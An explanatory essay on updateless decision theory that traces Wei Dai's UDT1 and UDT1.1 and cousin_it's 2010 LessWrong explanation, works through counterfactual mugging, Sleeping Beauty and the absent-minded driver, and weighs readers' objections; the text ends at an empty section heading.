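# "Another attempt to explain UDT" (2010) and the objections to updateless decision theory

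## Wei Dai's theory and its first revision, UDT1.1

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. According to updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent should act on the plan that looked best before it observed anything, even if its observations have since made another act look better. Wei Dai proposed UDT in August 2009 on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started earlier that year.

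The theory is easiest to understand through a problem that ordinary decision theories handle badly, *Counterfactual Mugging*, which Vladimir Nesov posted on LessWrong in March 2009. Omega, an imaginary and wholly trustworthy being that predicts what an agent would do, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You first learn of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks you for the money.

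Most agents in decision theory update after an observation, dropping the possibilities it rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. When such an agent hears "tails", it cuts the probability of heads from one half to zero, compares losing $100 with losing nothing, and refuses to pay. Omega can foresee this, so the agent would have received nothing on heads. Yet before the toss, being an agent that pays was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being one that refuses was worth nothing. An updating agent that learned about the game in advance would have wanted to be one that pays, but would stop wanting this once it learned that the coin had landed tails.

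Nesov set up the problem to rule out the easy reasons for paying. You had no warning, so you couldn't sign a contract that fines you $1,000 for refusing, which would have made paying in your interest. The coin is deterministic, so there is no other branch of a quantum universe in which another you collects the prize. And Omega will never come back, so a reputation for paying would not benefit you.

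LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists the main decision theories' verdicts on the problem. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. A CDT agent refuses to pay, since handing over $100 now causes nothing good. An agent following evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for, also refuses. The wiki lists a UDT agent as paying and calls the verdict of timeless decision theory (TDT) undefined. Under TDT, which is Yudkowsky's theory, an agent chooses as if it set the output of every copy of its decision procedure.

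By August 2009 Yudkowsky had discussed TDT on LessWrong but had not published it. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so he tried to build an alternative from ideas then circulating on the site. He posted the result, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August. It did not yet use the name "updateless". Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* lists an earlier sketch by Dai, a mailing-list message of March 2006, and dates his revision of the theory to February 2010. Dai named the revision UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. Both versions were already public when *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) appeared on 14 November 2010. Its author, another LessWrong user writing under a pseudonym, was trying to make Dai's theory clearer to other readers.

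### How UDT1 chooses

Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. You have your own source code, S, and an input string, X, containing all your memories and current sensory data. You must return an output, Y. Simply running S to find Y doesn't help, because the question is what S should be.

Dai begins with consequences inside pure computation. If S returns Y on input X, then every program that calls S with X receives Y, and one can trace how the rest of that program's run differs from the run it would have had with another output. Your choice of output also affects programs that never call S. If a program calls a different routine, S′, that always gives the same output as S, then its run logically depends on your choice too. So does the run of a program whose routine gives only the first bit of S's output. A decision can therefore bear on a prediction that someone has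 already made, even if the predictor didn't run S, as long as it ran something whose output is logically tied to S's in this way.

Dai connects computations to the physical world by treating each possible universe as a program, called a world program, that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent doesn't know which universe it lives in, so its designer gives it a list of world programs, P1, P2, P3 and so on, and a utility function over the ways they might all run. If what the agent wants in one universe doesn't depend on what happens in another, the utility function reduces to a fixed weight for each universe and a utility for each way that universe might run. Dai suggests that the list include every mathematical structure by default, on the grounds that nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that all of them physically exist.

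The agent usually can't work out exactly how these programs would run. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine, the "mathematical intuition", that takes a candidate output and returns probabilities for the various ways the programs might go. Dai did not say how it works and called the reasoning it would need an open problem. The rest is a search: try each possible Y, compute its expected utility, and return the best. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a short formal note on both versions of the theory, writes the quantity to maximise as

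EU_X(Y) = the sum, over every E, of M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is the utility of the programs running that way. M is the mathematical intuition, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to one.

This procedure never updates the probabilities of the world programs. If a world program never calls S with X, and nothing in it depends logically on what S would do with X, it adds the same amount to the score of every Y. The agent can therefore ignore that program when comparing outputs, without setting its probability to zero or rescaling the other probabilities.

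Dai gives an example to show that such an agent can still act as if it learns. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, S must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. S's input is the list of draws so far. S never revises its beliefs about the order of the balls. It chooses the answers with the highest average score across all possible orders. But its answer to a particular list of draws only matters in the orders that begin with that list, and among those orders, the share with a red ball next equals the share of red among the balls remaining. So S answers 5/10, then 4/9 if the first ball was red, then 3/8 if the second was red too, which are the same numbers a Bayesian would give by updating after each draw.

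The two methods agree here because an answer given in one situation doesn't affect any other. In counterfactual mugging it does, because what you would do on tails determines what you receive on heads.

Dai modelled the problem as a program too. In Dai's version heads is the side that costs money; with the sides swapped to match the telling above, it works as follows. The agent starts with $100. If the coin is tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and takes away $100 if S returns "give $100". If the coin is heads, it calls a separate routine that predicts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". Each side of the coin has weight 0.5, and utility equals money. With a perfect predictor the two outputs compare like this:

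| What S returns on "tails" | Money after tails | Money after heads | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is Nesov's $4,950. The agent calculates it after learning that the coin fell tails, but still gives heads its original probability.

Omega's predictions can be imperfect. Dai only requires that the mathematical intuition assign a sufficiently higher probability to the prediction "give $100" if S returns "give $100" than if it doesn't. Paying costs $50 on average, and each percentage point it adds to the chance of a favourable prediction is worth $50, so paying is the better choice if it adds more than one point. If Omega predicts correctly with probability p whether you pay or refuse, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − p). Paying is therefore better when p exceeds 0.505, which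 is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

The weights matter just as much. A commenter on Nesov's post invented "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If q is the probability, judged at the outset, of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a payer's expected gain is $4,950(1 − q) and a refuser's is $10,000q. Paying is the better plan only while q is below about 0.33, so UDT does not imply that one should always pay. The case for paying relies on the fact that Nesov's story gives no reason to take No-mega seriously.

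### The two copies

In February 2010 Dai reported a problem that UDT1 seemed unable to solve. Omega tells you that it has just copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2, and that you are number 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

This is trivial for a person with a moment to plan, but not for UDT1. On input 1, UDT1 compares only the consequences of returning A and of returning B, which depend on how its own output, S(1), bears on the other copy's output, S(2). Dai considered both possibilities.

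Suppose first that if copy 1 returns A, copy 2 must also return A. Nothing distinguishes the two options, so the same must hold for B. The copies then make the same choice either way, and both get nothing.

Suppose instead that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B, and S(1) = B implies S(2) = A. Now A and B both appear to be worth $10, so the agent is indifferent and may as well return A. But the copy with the number 2 runs the same code and reasons the same way, so it also returns A. Again neither copy gets anything, and the assumption that their outputs would differ is false.

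Dai's repair was to have the agent choose a policy, a complete plan that assigns an output to every input it might receive. When UDT1.1 receives an input, it first puts that input aside and evaluates all the policies. In this game there are four:

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | $0 |
| Second | B | B | $0 |
| Third | A | B | $10 |
| Fourth | B | A | $10 |

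The third and fourth tie. The agent breaks the tie by some fixed rule, such as taking the earlier one on the list. Both copies choose the third because they run the same code. Each copy looks up its own number only after making this choice. Copy 1 finds A and copy 2 finds B, so they collect $10 each.

In McAllister's notation the change is small. With f standing for a policy, the two versions are:

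- UDT1, on input X, picks the Y with the highest sum of M(X, Y, E) × U(E).
- UDT1.1 picks the f with the highest sum of M(f, E) × U(E), and then returns f(X).

The expected-utility calculation no longer includes the input. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers its best policy never has to repeat the calculation. But the first calculation may be enormous, because Dai counts the agent's entire memory as part of the input. The number of possible inputs may therefore be unlimited, and McAllister noted in discussion that a brute-force search would then have to find the best of infinitely many policies.

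Dai said that the 2009 post had left the choice of a whole policy implicit because he had assumed that picking the best output for each input would produce the best policy. Later writers have tended to treat policies as central from the start. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call this "policy selection" and describe it as the first of two ideas behind Dai's theory. They argue that an agent that selects policies can always imitate one that conditions on its observations, by selecting the policy that such an agent would follow, but the reverse isn't always possible.

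Some people have tried to get the same results without giving up updating. For instance, a CDT agent might reason that Omega could be predicting it by simulation, that it could itself be the simulation, and that paying might then cause the real agent to receive the prize. This reasoning works in some cases, but *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) proves that in some simple problems CDT does not arrive at the policy that was best beforehand. The proof covers every theory the agent could use to assign probabilities to where and who it is, provided that the theory meets certain conditions.

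### Was it really a fault?

Some of Dai's readers replied with solutions to the two-copies game, but Dai was asking whether an agent could reach the solution purely by considering how its own output correlates with the outputs of its copies. McAllister's objection was more serious, because it used Dai's own definitions. UDT1 does not specify what the mathematical intuition contains, and McAllister gave an example with which UDT1 wins. In it, copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, so it returns A. Copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will return A, so it returns B, which makes both predictions correct and gets both copies paid.

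Nesov called this cheating. Anyone who chooses the intuition to suit the game can "prove" that some UDT1 agent succeeds at anything, and can just as easily prove that some UDT1 agent makes the worst available choice.

McAllister then tried to derive the intuition instead of stipulating it, using three conditions that don't specify which choice is correct. The intuition must predict with certainty what would follow from each output. The agent must receive the utility it expects. And if someone changed one copy's output while leaving everything else alone, the result must match the intuition's prediction for that output. McAllister found that exactly two intuitions meet all three conditions, one leading to A and B and the other to B and A, and that both win.

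Nesov was still not satisfied, and I think the objection holds even against this better argument.

Two intuitions remain, and nothing in the game favours either, so an agent that can't tell which is correct shouldn't be certain. A builder can't pick one for the agent, because the mathematical intuition is supposed to be a general method for estimating how programs run and can't be adjusted for each game. McAllister eventually accepted that the argument made little progress without a reason why such a general method would be certain in this game.

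Nesov, however, did not fully agree with Dai. He argued that because the inputs "1" and "2" are different, a good intuition might treat them differently and lead each copy to favor a different option. Dai answered that nothing in UDT1 as written would cause this. Neither could settle the matter because the mathematical intuition was unspecified. McAllister's example shows only that UDT1 can succeed in the two-copies game, without guaranteeing that it will. UDT1.1 needs far less from the intuition, because once a policy fixes both outputs, the agent only has to notice that they differ.

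In a later discussion, cousin_it gave a game to show that UDT1.1 does more than break ties like the one between the third and fourth policies. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the instructions may differ. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does.

There is no tie here, since obeying is clearly the best policy. But cousin_it had in mind a version of UDT1 in which the agent acts on proofs of statements like "if every copy that receives this input does X, the utility will be exactly Y". An agent told to press button 1 can't prove any such statement about pressing it, because the payoff also depends on the other player, who may have been told to press button 2. A UDT1.1 agent considers the policy "press whichever button you are told to", which covers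 both players, and can prove that it yields $500.

The example is less troublesome for Dai's original UDT1, which uses probabilities instead of proofs. Obeying pays at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, so almost any estimate of what the other player will do favours obeying. cousin_it granted that the difference between the two versions might become less clear in that setting, and thought that only a formal account of mathematical intuition would show how much.

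Dai said at the outset that this repair is straightforward only when all the agents share the same source code and the same preferences. Copies of one agent can each work out the same best policy and trust the others to follow it. Agents who want different things have no single best policy, and Dai took the two-copies game as a bad sign for them, because if reasoning about logical correlation could fail even between copies with identical aims, it seemed unlikely to be enough for fair cooperation between strangers.

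## What the November 2010 explanation says

cousin_it thought the term "decision theory" had become too muddled to start from, and so opened with truth and probability. The example is Sleeping Beauty, a well-known puzzle about memory loss. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her once, on Monday. On tails they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell these awakenings apart. Does it make sense for her to ask which day it is?

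According to cousin_it, Dai's core idea is that you can "act as if there were no fact of the matter" about what day it is. Until Sleeping Beauty learns whether it is Monday or Tuesday, she should think of it as both. This is counterintuitive, because there is plainly a fact about what day it is. There also seems to be a fact about whether you are a real person or a simulation of one, which is why people try to assign probabilities to each.

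A bet makes this clearer. Suppose that at every awakening someone offers Beauty a ticket that costs c dollars and pays $1 if the coin fell tails. She makes the same choice each time. If she buys, she loses c on heads and gains 2(1 − c) on tails, when she buys twice. The average is 1 − 1.5c, so she should pay up to about 67 cents. If the experimenters honour only one ticket per experiment, the average is 0.5 − c and she should pay up to 50 cents. Philosophers disagree about whether a waking Beauty should give tails a probability of 2/3 or 1/2, but she can price both tickets without taking a side.

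The LessWrong user AlephNeil defended the use of probabilities in an earlier explanation of Dai's theory, *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), arguing that they have definite values once the agent's strategy is fixed. AlephNeil's method for calculating them adds a clock to Beauty's room and has her wake at a random time. Conditioning on the time she reads gives each of the three possible awakenings a probability of 1/3, so the probability of tails is 2/3. But AlephNeil conceded in the comments that a different method gives 1/2, and had no absolute justification for preferring the first. An agent that follows cousin_it's advice doesn't have to choose between the two methods.

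### The rule, and the constant that drops out

cousin_it then states the rule. Each possible universe has a weight, which the agent never changes, and the agent has a utility function over what happens in each. When it faces a decision, it finds all its copies, in all the universes, that face the same decision with the same information. These make up its information set. It makes one choice for the whole set, the one whose logical consequences have the highest weighted total. If a is a possible choice, the quantity to maximise is

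V(a) = the sum, over every universe i, of w_i × U_i(a)

where w_i is the weight of universe i and U_i(a) is the utility of what happens there if every member of the information set chooses a.

This is simpler than McAllister's formula for UDT1 because it leaves out the mathematical intuition. cousin_it writes of what a decision "logically implies", as though the agent could always work that out. When it can't, U_i(a) has to become an average over the ways universe i might run, and the formula again needs the mathematical intuition, which Dai's theory doesn't specify.

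Dai's urn had already shown that an agent can keep its weights fixed and still act as if it learns. cousin_it's explanation is that useful information is "magically taken into account" by the choice of information set, since universes that the decision can't affect add only a constant. If C is the total from those universes, then

V(a) = C + the sum, over the affected universes only, of w_i × U_i(a)

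C is the same for every a, so it cancels when the agent compares two choices.

Take a traveller who has just heard a forecast of rain. Carrying an umbrella costs 1 unit of utility, and getting wet costs 5.

| Universe | Weight | Umbrella after hearing "rain" | No umbrella after hearing "rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast rain, rain falls | 0.3 | −1 | −5 |
| Forecast rain, stays dry | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
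| Forecast dry, rain falls | 0.1 | unaffected | unaffected |
| Forecast dry, stays dry | 0.5 | unaffected | unaffected |

With the original weights, taking the umbrella scores −0.4 + C and going without scores −1.5 + C. A Bayesian would discard the bottom two rows and divide the remaining weights by 0.4 so that they add up to one, which makes the scores −1 and −3.75. Dropping C from both scores and dividing them by 0.4 doesn't change which is higher, so both agents take the umbrella. The traveller who doesn't update still uses the forecast to work out which universes the choice affects.

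A reader, Vladimir_M, was unsure of having understood this and restated it in Dai's terms, saying that considering only the programs that might be calling S with the input received replaces updating. cousin_it agreed with the paraphrase. JGWeissman also accepted the claim and objected only to the word "magically".

### How a choice on tails can matter on heads

The claim is harder to reconcile with counterfactual mugging. cousin_it writes that your decision can't affect universes containing copies of you with different knowledge. But when Omega asks you for $100, you know that the coin fell tails, which no copy of you in the heads universe knows. Taken literally, this means the heads universe is part of the constant. Paying would then lose $100 and gain nothing, yet cousin_it goes on to say that you should pay because your decision affects both universes.

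A reader, NihilCredo, pointed out that you are supposed to think you are all your copies only until you learn which one you are, and in this problem you already know which one you are. About two years later, another reader, Normal_Anomaly, quoted the two passages and asked how they could both be right.

The heads universe also contains Omega's prediction, which is itself a run of your decision procedure on the input "tails". In reply to NihilCredo, cousin_it said that two places depend logically on your decision. One is you being asked for money, and the other is whatever settles Omega's decision on heads, which could be a simulation of you or any other computation that provably gives the same answer. pengvado told Normal_Anomaly much the same, and added that Omega's model of you needn't be conscious or be in a universe where the coin really fell tails.

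So the information set has to include accurate predictions of the agent as well as the agent's copies. AlephNeil had already made this explicit in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, which draws each problem as a tree of moves. Some moves belong to the player, some to chance, and some to a "telepathic robot" that acts on the player's strategy before the player has carried it out. AlephNeil argued that replacing the robot's move with a move by the player, made with the same information as the player's real move, gives an equivalent problem. Counterfactual mugging then becomes a game in which you move whichever way the coin lands, without knowing how it landed. Paying is obviously right in that game, but this won't persuade someone who doubts that the two games are equivalent.

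### The absent-minded driver

For a fully worked example, cousin_it refers readers to Dai's treatment of the absent-minded driver, a problem the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997. A driver's route has two junctions that look the same, and at the second the driver won't remember passing the first. The payoff is 0 for exiting at the first junction, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

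The driver can't plan to do one thing at the first junction and another at the second, but can leave the choice to chance. Let p be the probability of continuing, which must be the same at both. The driver exits at the second junction with probability p(1 − p) and passes both with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would earn 1 and always exiting would earn nothing.

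The puzzle begins when the driver reaches a junction and wonders which one it is. Every trip passes the first junction, and a fraction p of trips go on to the second. If one counts each arrival at a junction equally, the probability of being at the first is 1/(1 + p) and of being at the second p/(1 + p). From the first junction the plan is worth 4p − 3p², as before. From the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Averaging the two gives

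(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

and this is highest at p ≈ 0.53. The driver has learned nothing that wasn't certain from the start, since every trip reaches a junction, but now wants to exit more often.

The numerator is exactly twice the value of the original plan, because all the money comes from trips that reach the second junction, and the calculation counts each of those trips twice, once per junction. The denominator, 1 + p, is the average number of junctions per trip. By lowering p, the driver shrinks the denominator and so raises the average per junction. But the driver gets paid per trip, and the average per trip falls from about 1.33 to about 1.28.

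cousin_it's rule avoids this problem. Both junctions belong to one information set, so the driver chooses a single p for both, and the rule counts each possible trip once, weighted by its probability at the start. The driver can choose p = 2/3 at either junction without estimating which one it is.

Milano and Perea also get about 0.53 for a driver who sees an exit and updates, but they defend it. They argue that only a driver who adopts their solution is safe from a series of bets, offered at different times, that together guarantee a loss. That would be a reason to use 0.53 when someone is offering such bets. The problem as stated includes no bets, and the driver who sticks to 2/3 earns more on average.

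### The sealed box

cousin_it arrived at the post by way of a question about physics. Suppose two theories predict exactly the same observations. Is there any sense in believing one and not the other? An earlier post by the same author, *The Strong Occam’s Razor* (2010), gave the question a moral edge. You can press a button that seals a person in a box, where they will be tortured for fifty years and then burned. No evidence will ever get out, and to make sure of that you can throw the box away at nearly the speed of light. Now consider a theory on which the laws of physics make a local exception as soon as the box closes, and the victim vanishes unharmed. It matches every observation you will ever make just as well as ordinary physics does. If only observations count, you have no reason to prefer ordinary physics, and so no clear reason not to press the button.

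The cryptographer Hal Finney pointed out the connection with Dai's ideas. We can treat each universe as the output of a computer program and feed random bits to a computer that can run any program. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ, so a short program is far more likely to come up than a long one. If each universe's weight is the probability that the computer produces it this way, the weights form the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior.

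Describing the exception takes extra bits, because the program has to specify which box, where and when. If it takes 20 extra bits, the universes in which the victim vanishes have about a millionth of the weight of those in which the victim suffers. Measured by weight, pressing the button therefore does terrible harm in nearly all of these universes. cousin_it concludes that you shouldn't press it, and that you can decide this without deciding which theory is "correct".

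An ordinary Bayesian who thinks simple laws more probable would also leave the button alone. One reader of *The Strong Occam's Razor* made nearly the same point, saying that theories that imply different unobservable events are different theories, distinguished by their prior probability. The example therefore counts against the view that theories with the same observable predictions are the same theory. It gives no reason to prefer UDT to a theory with updating, since both recommend the same choice given the same weights.

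### What the weights are

In the comments, AlephNeil asked why the weights shouldn't be called probabilities if they serve the same purpose. AlephNeil also offered a one-line version of the theory: choose the strategy that maximises your unconditional expected utility. "Unconditional" means calculated without updating. This formula comes from AlephNeil's May 2010 post and gives the same answers as cousin_it's weighted sum.

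cousin_it replied by asking what they would be probabilities *of*. A program that sorts the list (1, 3, 2) is running in every universe where anything sorts that list. From the program's point of view there is no fact about which of these universes it is "in", so there is nothing for a probability of being in one of them to measure. cousin_it wanted readers to think of their own reasoning in the same way.

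This point concerns what the numbers mean, so AlephNeil can accept it without changing any calculations. It leaves open where the numbers come from, which Dai had discussed in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009). On one reading, only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is. On another, all of them are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in. On a third, some worlds are more real than others. Dai leaned towards a fourth, on which all possible worlds are real and the weights express how much you care about each. The arbitrariness of the other readings troubled him. A prior is supposed to represent total ignorance, but any particular prior has some information built into it. Even the universal prior depends on the choice of universal computer, and we have no basis for choosing one. This arbitrariness looks like a defect if the weights are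 beliefs, but it may be acceptable if they are values.

One of Dai's readers objected to that reading by asking why, if the weights are up to me, I shouldn't care only about the worlds where everything goes my way. The reply was that people don't care only about those worlds. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not start putting all their money into lottery tickets. This seems right about people, but it doesn't show that an agent with wishful weights would be making a mistake, and on Dai's reading it is hard to see what could show it. *Probabilities are not the right concept*, a later post that builds on Dai's ideas among others, continues the debate. It starts from the remark that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world, and looks for something to replace probabilities.

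Nesov thought that Dai's restriction to computable universes and his use of the universal prior were wrong for most preferences, including human ones, though he valued UDT as an unconfused way of setting up a decision problem. cousin_it first replied with Yudkowsky's argument that using the prior doesn't commit you to thinking the universe is computable, because you are only trying to do as well as any computable agent could. Nesov asked what you would be trying to do well at, and objected that if it is prediction, and the universe isn't computable, the predictions may have nothing to do with the universe.

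cousin_it then gave up the ground altogether and said that the universal prior isn't part of UDT proper. UDT can run on any prior, and toy problems use small ones made for the purpose. JGWeissman had noticed something similar about counterfactual mugging. We give heads and tails equal weight because we see no reason for either to have more, and nobody has calculated what the universal prior would assign to them.

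I think this was the right reply, but it weakens the sealed box example. The post says UDT gives "a very definite answer" there, but that answer comes entirely from the weights. An agent that gave most of its weight to universes with convenient exceptions could follow the same rule and press the button.

### Where the constant term fails

With predictions included in the information set, the constant-term claim holds for every problem so far. It doesn't hold for the problem with two copies, numbered 1 and 2, who each get $10 only if one chooses A and the other chooses B.

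Copy 1 knows that its number is 1. Copy 2 lives in the same universe but doesn't share that information, so it lies outside copy 1's information set. According to the post, your decision can't affect universes that contain copies of you with different states of knowledge. Yet copy 1's decision does affect this universe, since changing A to B can win or lose the money for both copies.

On a more generous reading, only universes with *no* member of the information set are constant. That is true here, but it doesn't help copy 1 choose. The rule requires a value for U(A), the utility if the information set chooses A, and that value is $10 each if copy 2 chooses B and nothing if copy 2 chooses A. The weighted sum therefore has no definite value until the choice of copy 2's information set is specified.

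Choosing separately for each information set is safe when the utility of every universe is a sum of parts that each depend on one information set's choice. I then need to consider only the part that depends on my choice, because the rest is constant. Choosing separately fails in this game because the utility is not such a sum. Let U(x, y) be what each copy gets when copy 1 chooses x and copy 2 chooses y. If U were a sum of one part depending on x and another depending on y, then U(A, A) + U(B, B) would equal U(A, B) + U(B, A), because both totals would contain the same four parts. In this game the first total is $0 and the second is $20.

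AlephNeil came close to this condition in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, noting that for a player who forgets nothing and faces no predictors, each information state is a separate problem if the utility is a sum of amounts earned at each move. Dai's urn, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, meets the condition because the total score is the sum of the scores for each draw. Counterfactual mugging also meets it, but because the player has a choice at only one information set.

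The driver passes only if one treats the probability p as the thing chosen. Dai's own program for the problem instead gives S a random string as input at each junction. The strings will usually differ, so the two junctions no longer share an information set. S has to find a policy, and the solution is to return "exit" on a third of all possible strings.

cousin_it's rule has no place for policies. It picks one choice for one information set, which makes it an explanation of UDT1 and not of UDT1.1. None of the post's examples would have revealed the difference, because in each of them a single choice settles everything that matters. AlephNeil's one-line version fits the revision better, provided that "strategy" means a plan for all the information sets together. cousin_it's formula needs the same change that McAllister's did, a policy f in place of the single choice a.

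## The objection that an updateless agent ignores what it knows

Even when Dai's theory evaluates policies instead of single choices, many readers still ask the more basic question of why anyone should act on probabilities they now know to be out of date. Commenting on cousin_it's post, the LessWrong user Vaniver argued that UDT is worthless if it really doesn't update, because a decision theory that ignores evidence is terrible. If UDT does take evidence into account indirectly, Vaniver asked, how does it differ from ordinary updating?

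### The blackjack table

Vaniver said that it seems unwise to carry ignorance forward. JGWeissman answered that a UDT agent does use its evidence, but to work out what its decision affects, possibly in several universes, rather than to build up knowledge of a single universe as a Bayesian would. When JGWeissman asked for an example of the problems Vaniver had in mind, Vaniver offered blackjack. A player decides whether to sit down, then how much to bet, and then sees the cards and decides how to play them. To Vaniver, thinking about the cards you drew in other universes looked like a distraction at best when making that last decision.

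cousin_it replied that what you would do with other cards doesn't follow from what you do with these, so the universes where you hold other cards add only a constant, and UDT recommends the same play as CDT.

This answers both halves of the dilemma. At an ordinary table, the two methods recommend the same play. They can differ only if something elsewhere depends on how you would play this hand. For example, the casino might predict how you play a bad hand and set your betting limit accordingly. JGWeissman compared UDT to relativity, which matches Newtonian physics for slow objects but not for fast ones.

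Vaniver answered that thinking about other universes is harmless only if checking that your decision doesn't affect them takes no effort. cousin_it replied that UDT is about "fundamental math, not efficient algorithms". It defines what an agent should maximise, and approximations can come later. Infinite binary expansions are also useless for practical arithmetic, but defining the real numbers correctly is still worthwhile.

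This works as a defence of a definition, since the best move in chess is still the best move when nobody has time to find it. But the comparison with real numbers is too favourable to UDT. If you cut off a binary expansion, you know how large the error can be, but nobody can bound the error in a rough version of UDT while the mathematical intuition remains unspecified. JGWeissman had asked elsewhere in the comments how an agent with limited computing power could approximate the ideal.

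cousin_it ended the reply about blackjack by conceding that the post's attempt at communication seemed to have failed. Vaniver said it had been worth a shot. The post was partly to blame, since it had packed its whole account of how evidence counts into a single sentence.

### Sunk costs and the losing ticket

Vaniver also thought that UDT makes people look back as well as ahead, and so invites the sunk-cost fallacy. JGWeissman defined the fallacy as caring more about making an earlier investment pay off than about getting the best result now, and asked where the earlier investment was in counterfactual mugging. Counterfactual mugging has no earlier investment, and UDT doesn't recommend the fallacy in cases that do have one. Suppose you have spent $60 on a concert ticket, you now feel ill, and going would be $10 worse for you than staying at home. Going scores −$70 and staying scores −$60,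 so UDT recommends staying, and the $60 doesn't affect the choice because it is in both totals.

Vaniver had a better example. Someone offers to sell you a lottery ticket that you know has lost. You shouldn't buy it in the hope that they would have made you the same offer if it had won. Would a UDT agent buy it?

To make the comparison with Omega exact, let a fair coin decide whether the ticket wins, let it cost $100 and pay $10,100, and let the seller show you the coin before you choose. There are four policies:

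| Policy | Gain if the ticket has lost | Gain if it has won | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy either way | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Buy only a known winner | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Buy only a known loser | −$100 | $0 | −$50 |
| Never buy | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Buying the ticket whether it wins or loses has the same payoffs as paying Omega. But a UDT agent buys only winners, because that policy is $50 better on average. Whatever you do about winning tickets, buying a known loser costs $50 on average and gains nothing.

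In counterfactual mugging, no policy is equivalent to buying only winners. Omega pays $10,000 on heads only to those who would have paid $100 on tails, so you can't refuse on tails and still collect on heads. The $100 loss therefore gains you something in this game but not in the other.

So Vaniver's example does not count against UDT, but a small change to it revives the disagreement. If the seller can tell who would buy a ticket they know will lose, and offers winning tickets only to those people, UDT recommends buying the losing ticket. This arithmetic can't remove the objection that buying it is absurd.

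### Reputation, bullies and selves who don't exist

Vaniver suspected that UDT was an overcomplicated way of telling people to care about their reputations. Caring about reputation leads to the same choices only if someone will find out what you did, and Nesov had excluded that possibility from counterfactual mugging. No one is watching the absent-minded driver either, but he still earns more by sticking to his original plan.

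Vaniver also suspected that UDT is designed for problems that can't exist. In about 2024, a reader called bokov asked for practical applications that don't depend on perfect predictors or on wondering whether you are a simulation. cousin_it listed simulations, predictors that needn't be perfect, amnesia, identical copies, and players with aligned interests. bokov replied that real predictors of behaviour are very imperfect, and asked what amnesia had in common with the rest. In all these cases, one way of choosing takes effect in more than one place. This shows that the theory has uses beyond reputation, although few people will ever encounter some of these cases, such as identical copies.

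In 2010 cousin_it gave a more everyday example, from an unfinished draft called "Taking UDT Seriously". Retaliating against bullies is worthwhile even when it does you great harm, because bullies who expect retaliation leave other possible versions of you alone. Suppose you lose 10 when you are attacked and a further 30 if you fight back. If bullies attack everyone who gives in, but only one in ten of those who would fight, then fighters lose 4 on average and those who give in lose 10.

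cousin_it admitted that bullies really pick their victims by some causal process, perhaps by smelling a willingness to fight back. Vaniver wasn't persuaded. If standing up to bullies helps you and others in the long run, that is reason enough to do it, and if it doesn't, the thought of selves who don't exist won't change anything.

Vaniver's reply leaves out the possibility that the fighter gets a real benefit that today's retaliation doesn't cause. Nine in ten bullies leave the fighter alone in the real world, but they have already decided to do so. Vaniver's point about nonexistent selves does apply to counterfactual mugging, where only a version of you in a world where the coin fell the other way gains from your payment.

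A reader of *SUDT*, a 2014 post by the LessWrong user Benja that sets out a small formal version of updateless theory, turned this into a precise objection. An agent's utility function can treat its own world differently from all others. If you have heard "tails" and care only about the world you are in, you are indifferent to what happens on heads. You should then refuse to pay, which is consistent with UDT.

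Benja agreed that a decision theory must take an agent's values as given, but argued against choosing values merely to reproduce the effects of updating. Benja imagined being a version that existed only as a computation nobody experiences, but whose choices affected the real world, and found that this version would still care what happened there. Choosing values this way also fails when a decision determines whether the agent exists. The agent must then assign a value to worlds where it doesn't exist, and ordinary updating doesn't supply one.

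In the same discussion, Dai himself doubted that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly, because the theory seems incompatible with selfishness. Two copies of a UDT agent care equally about what happens to copy 1, whereas each copy of a typical selfish person cares more about itself. Besides the arithmetic, the case for paying Omega therefore assumes that you still care, after hearing "tails", about the winnings of the person you would have been on heads.

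### A good disposition and an irrational act

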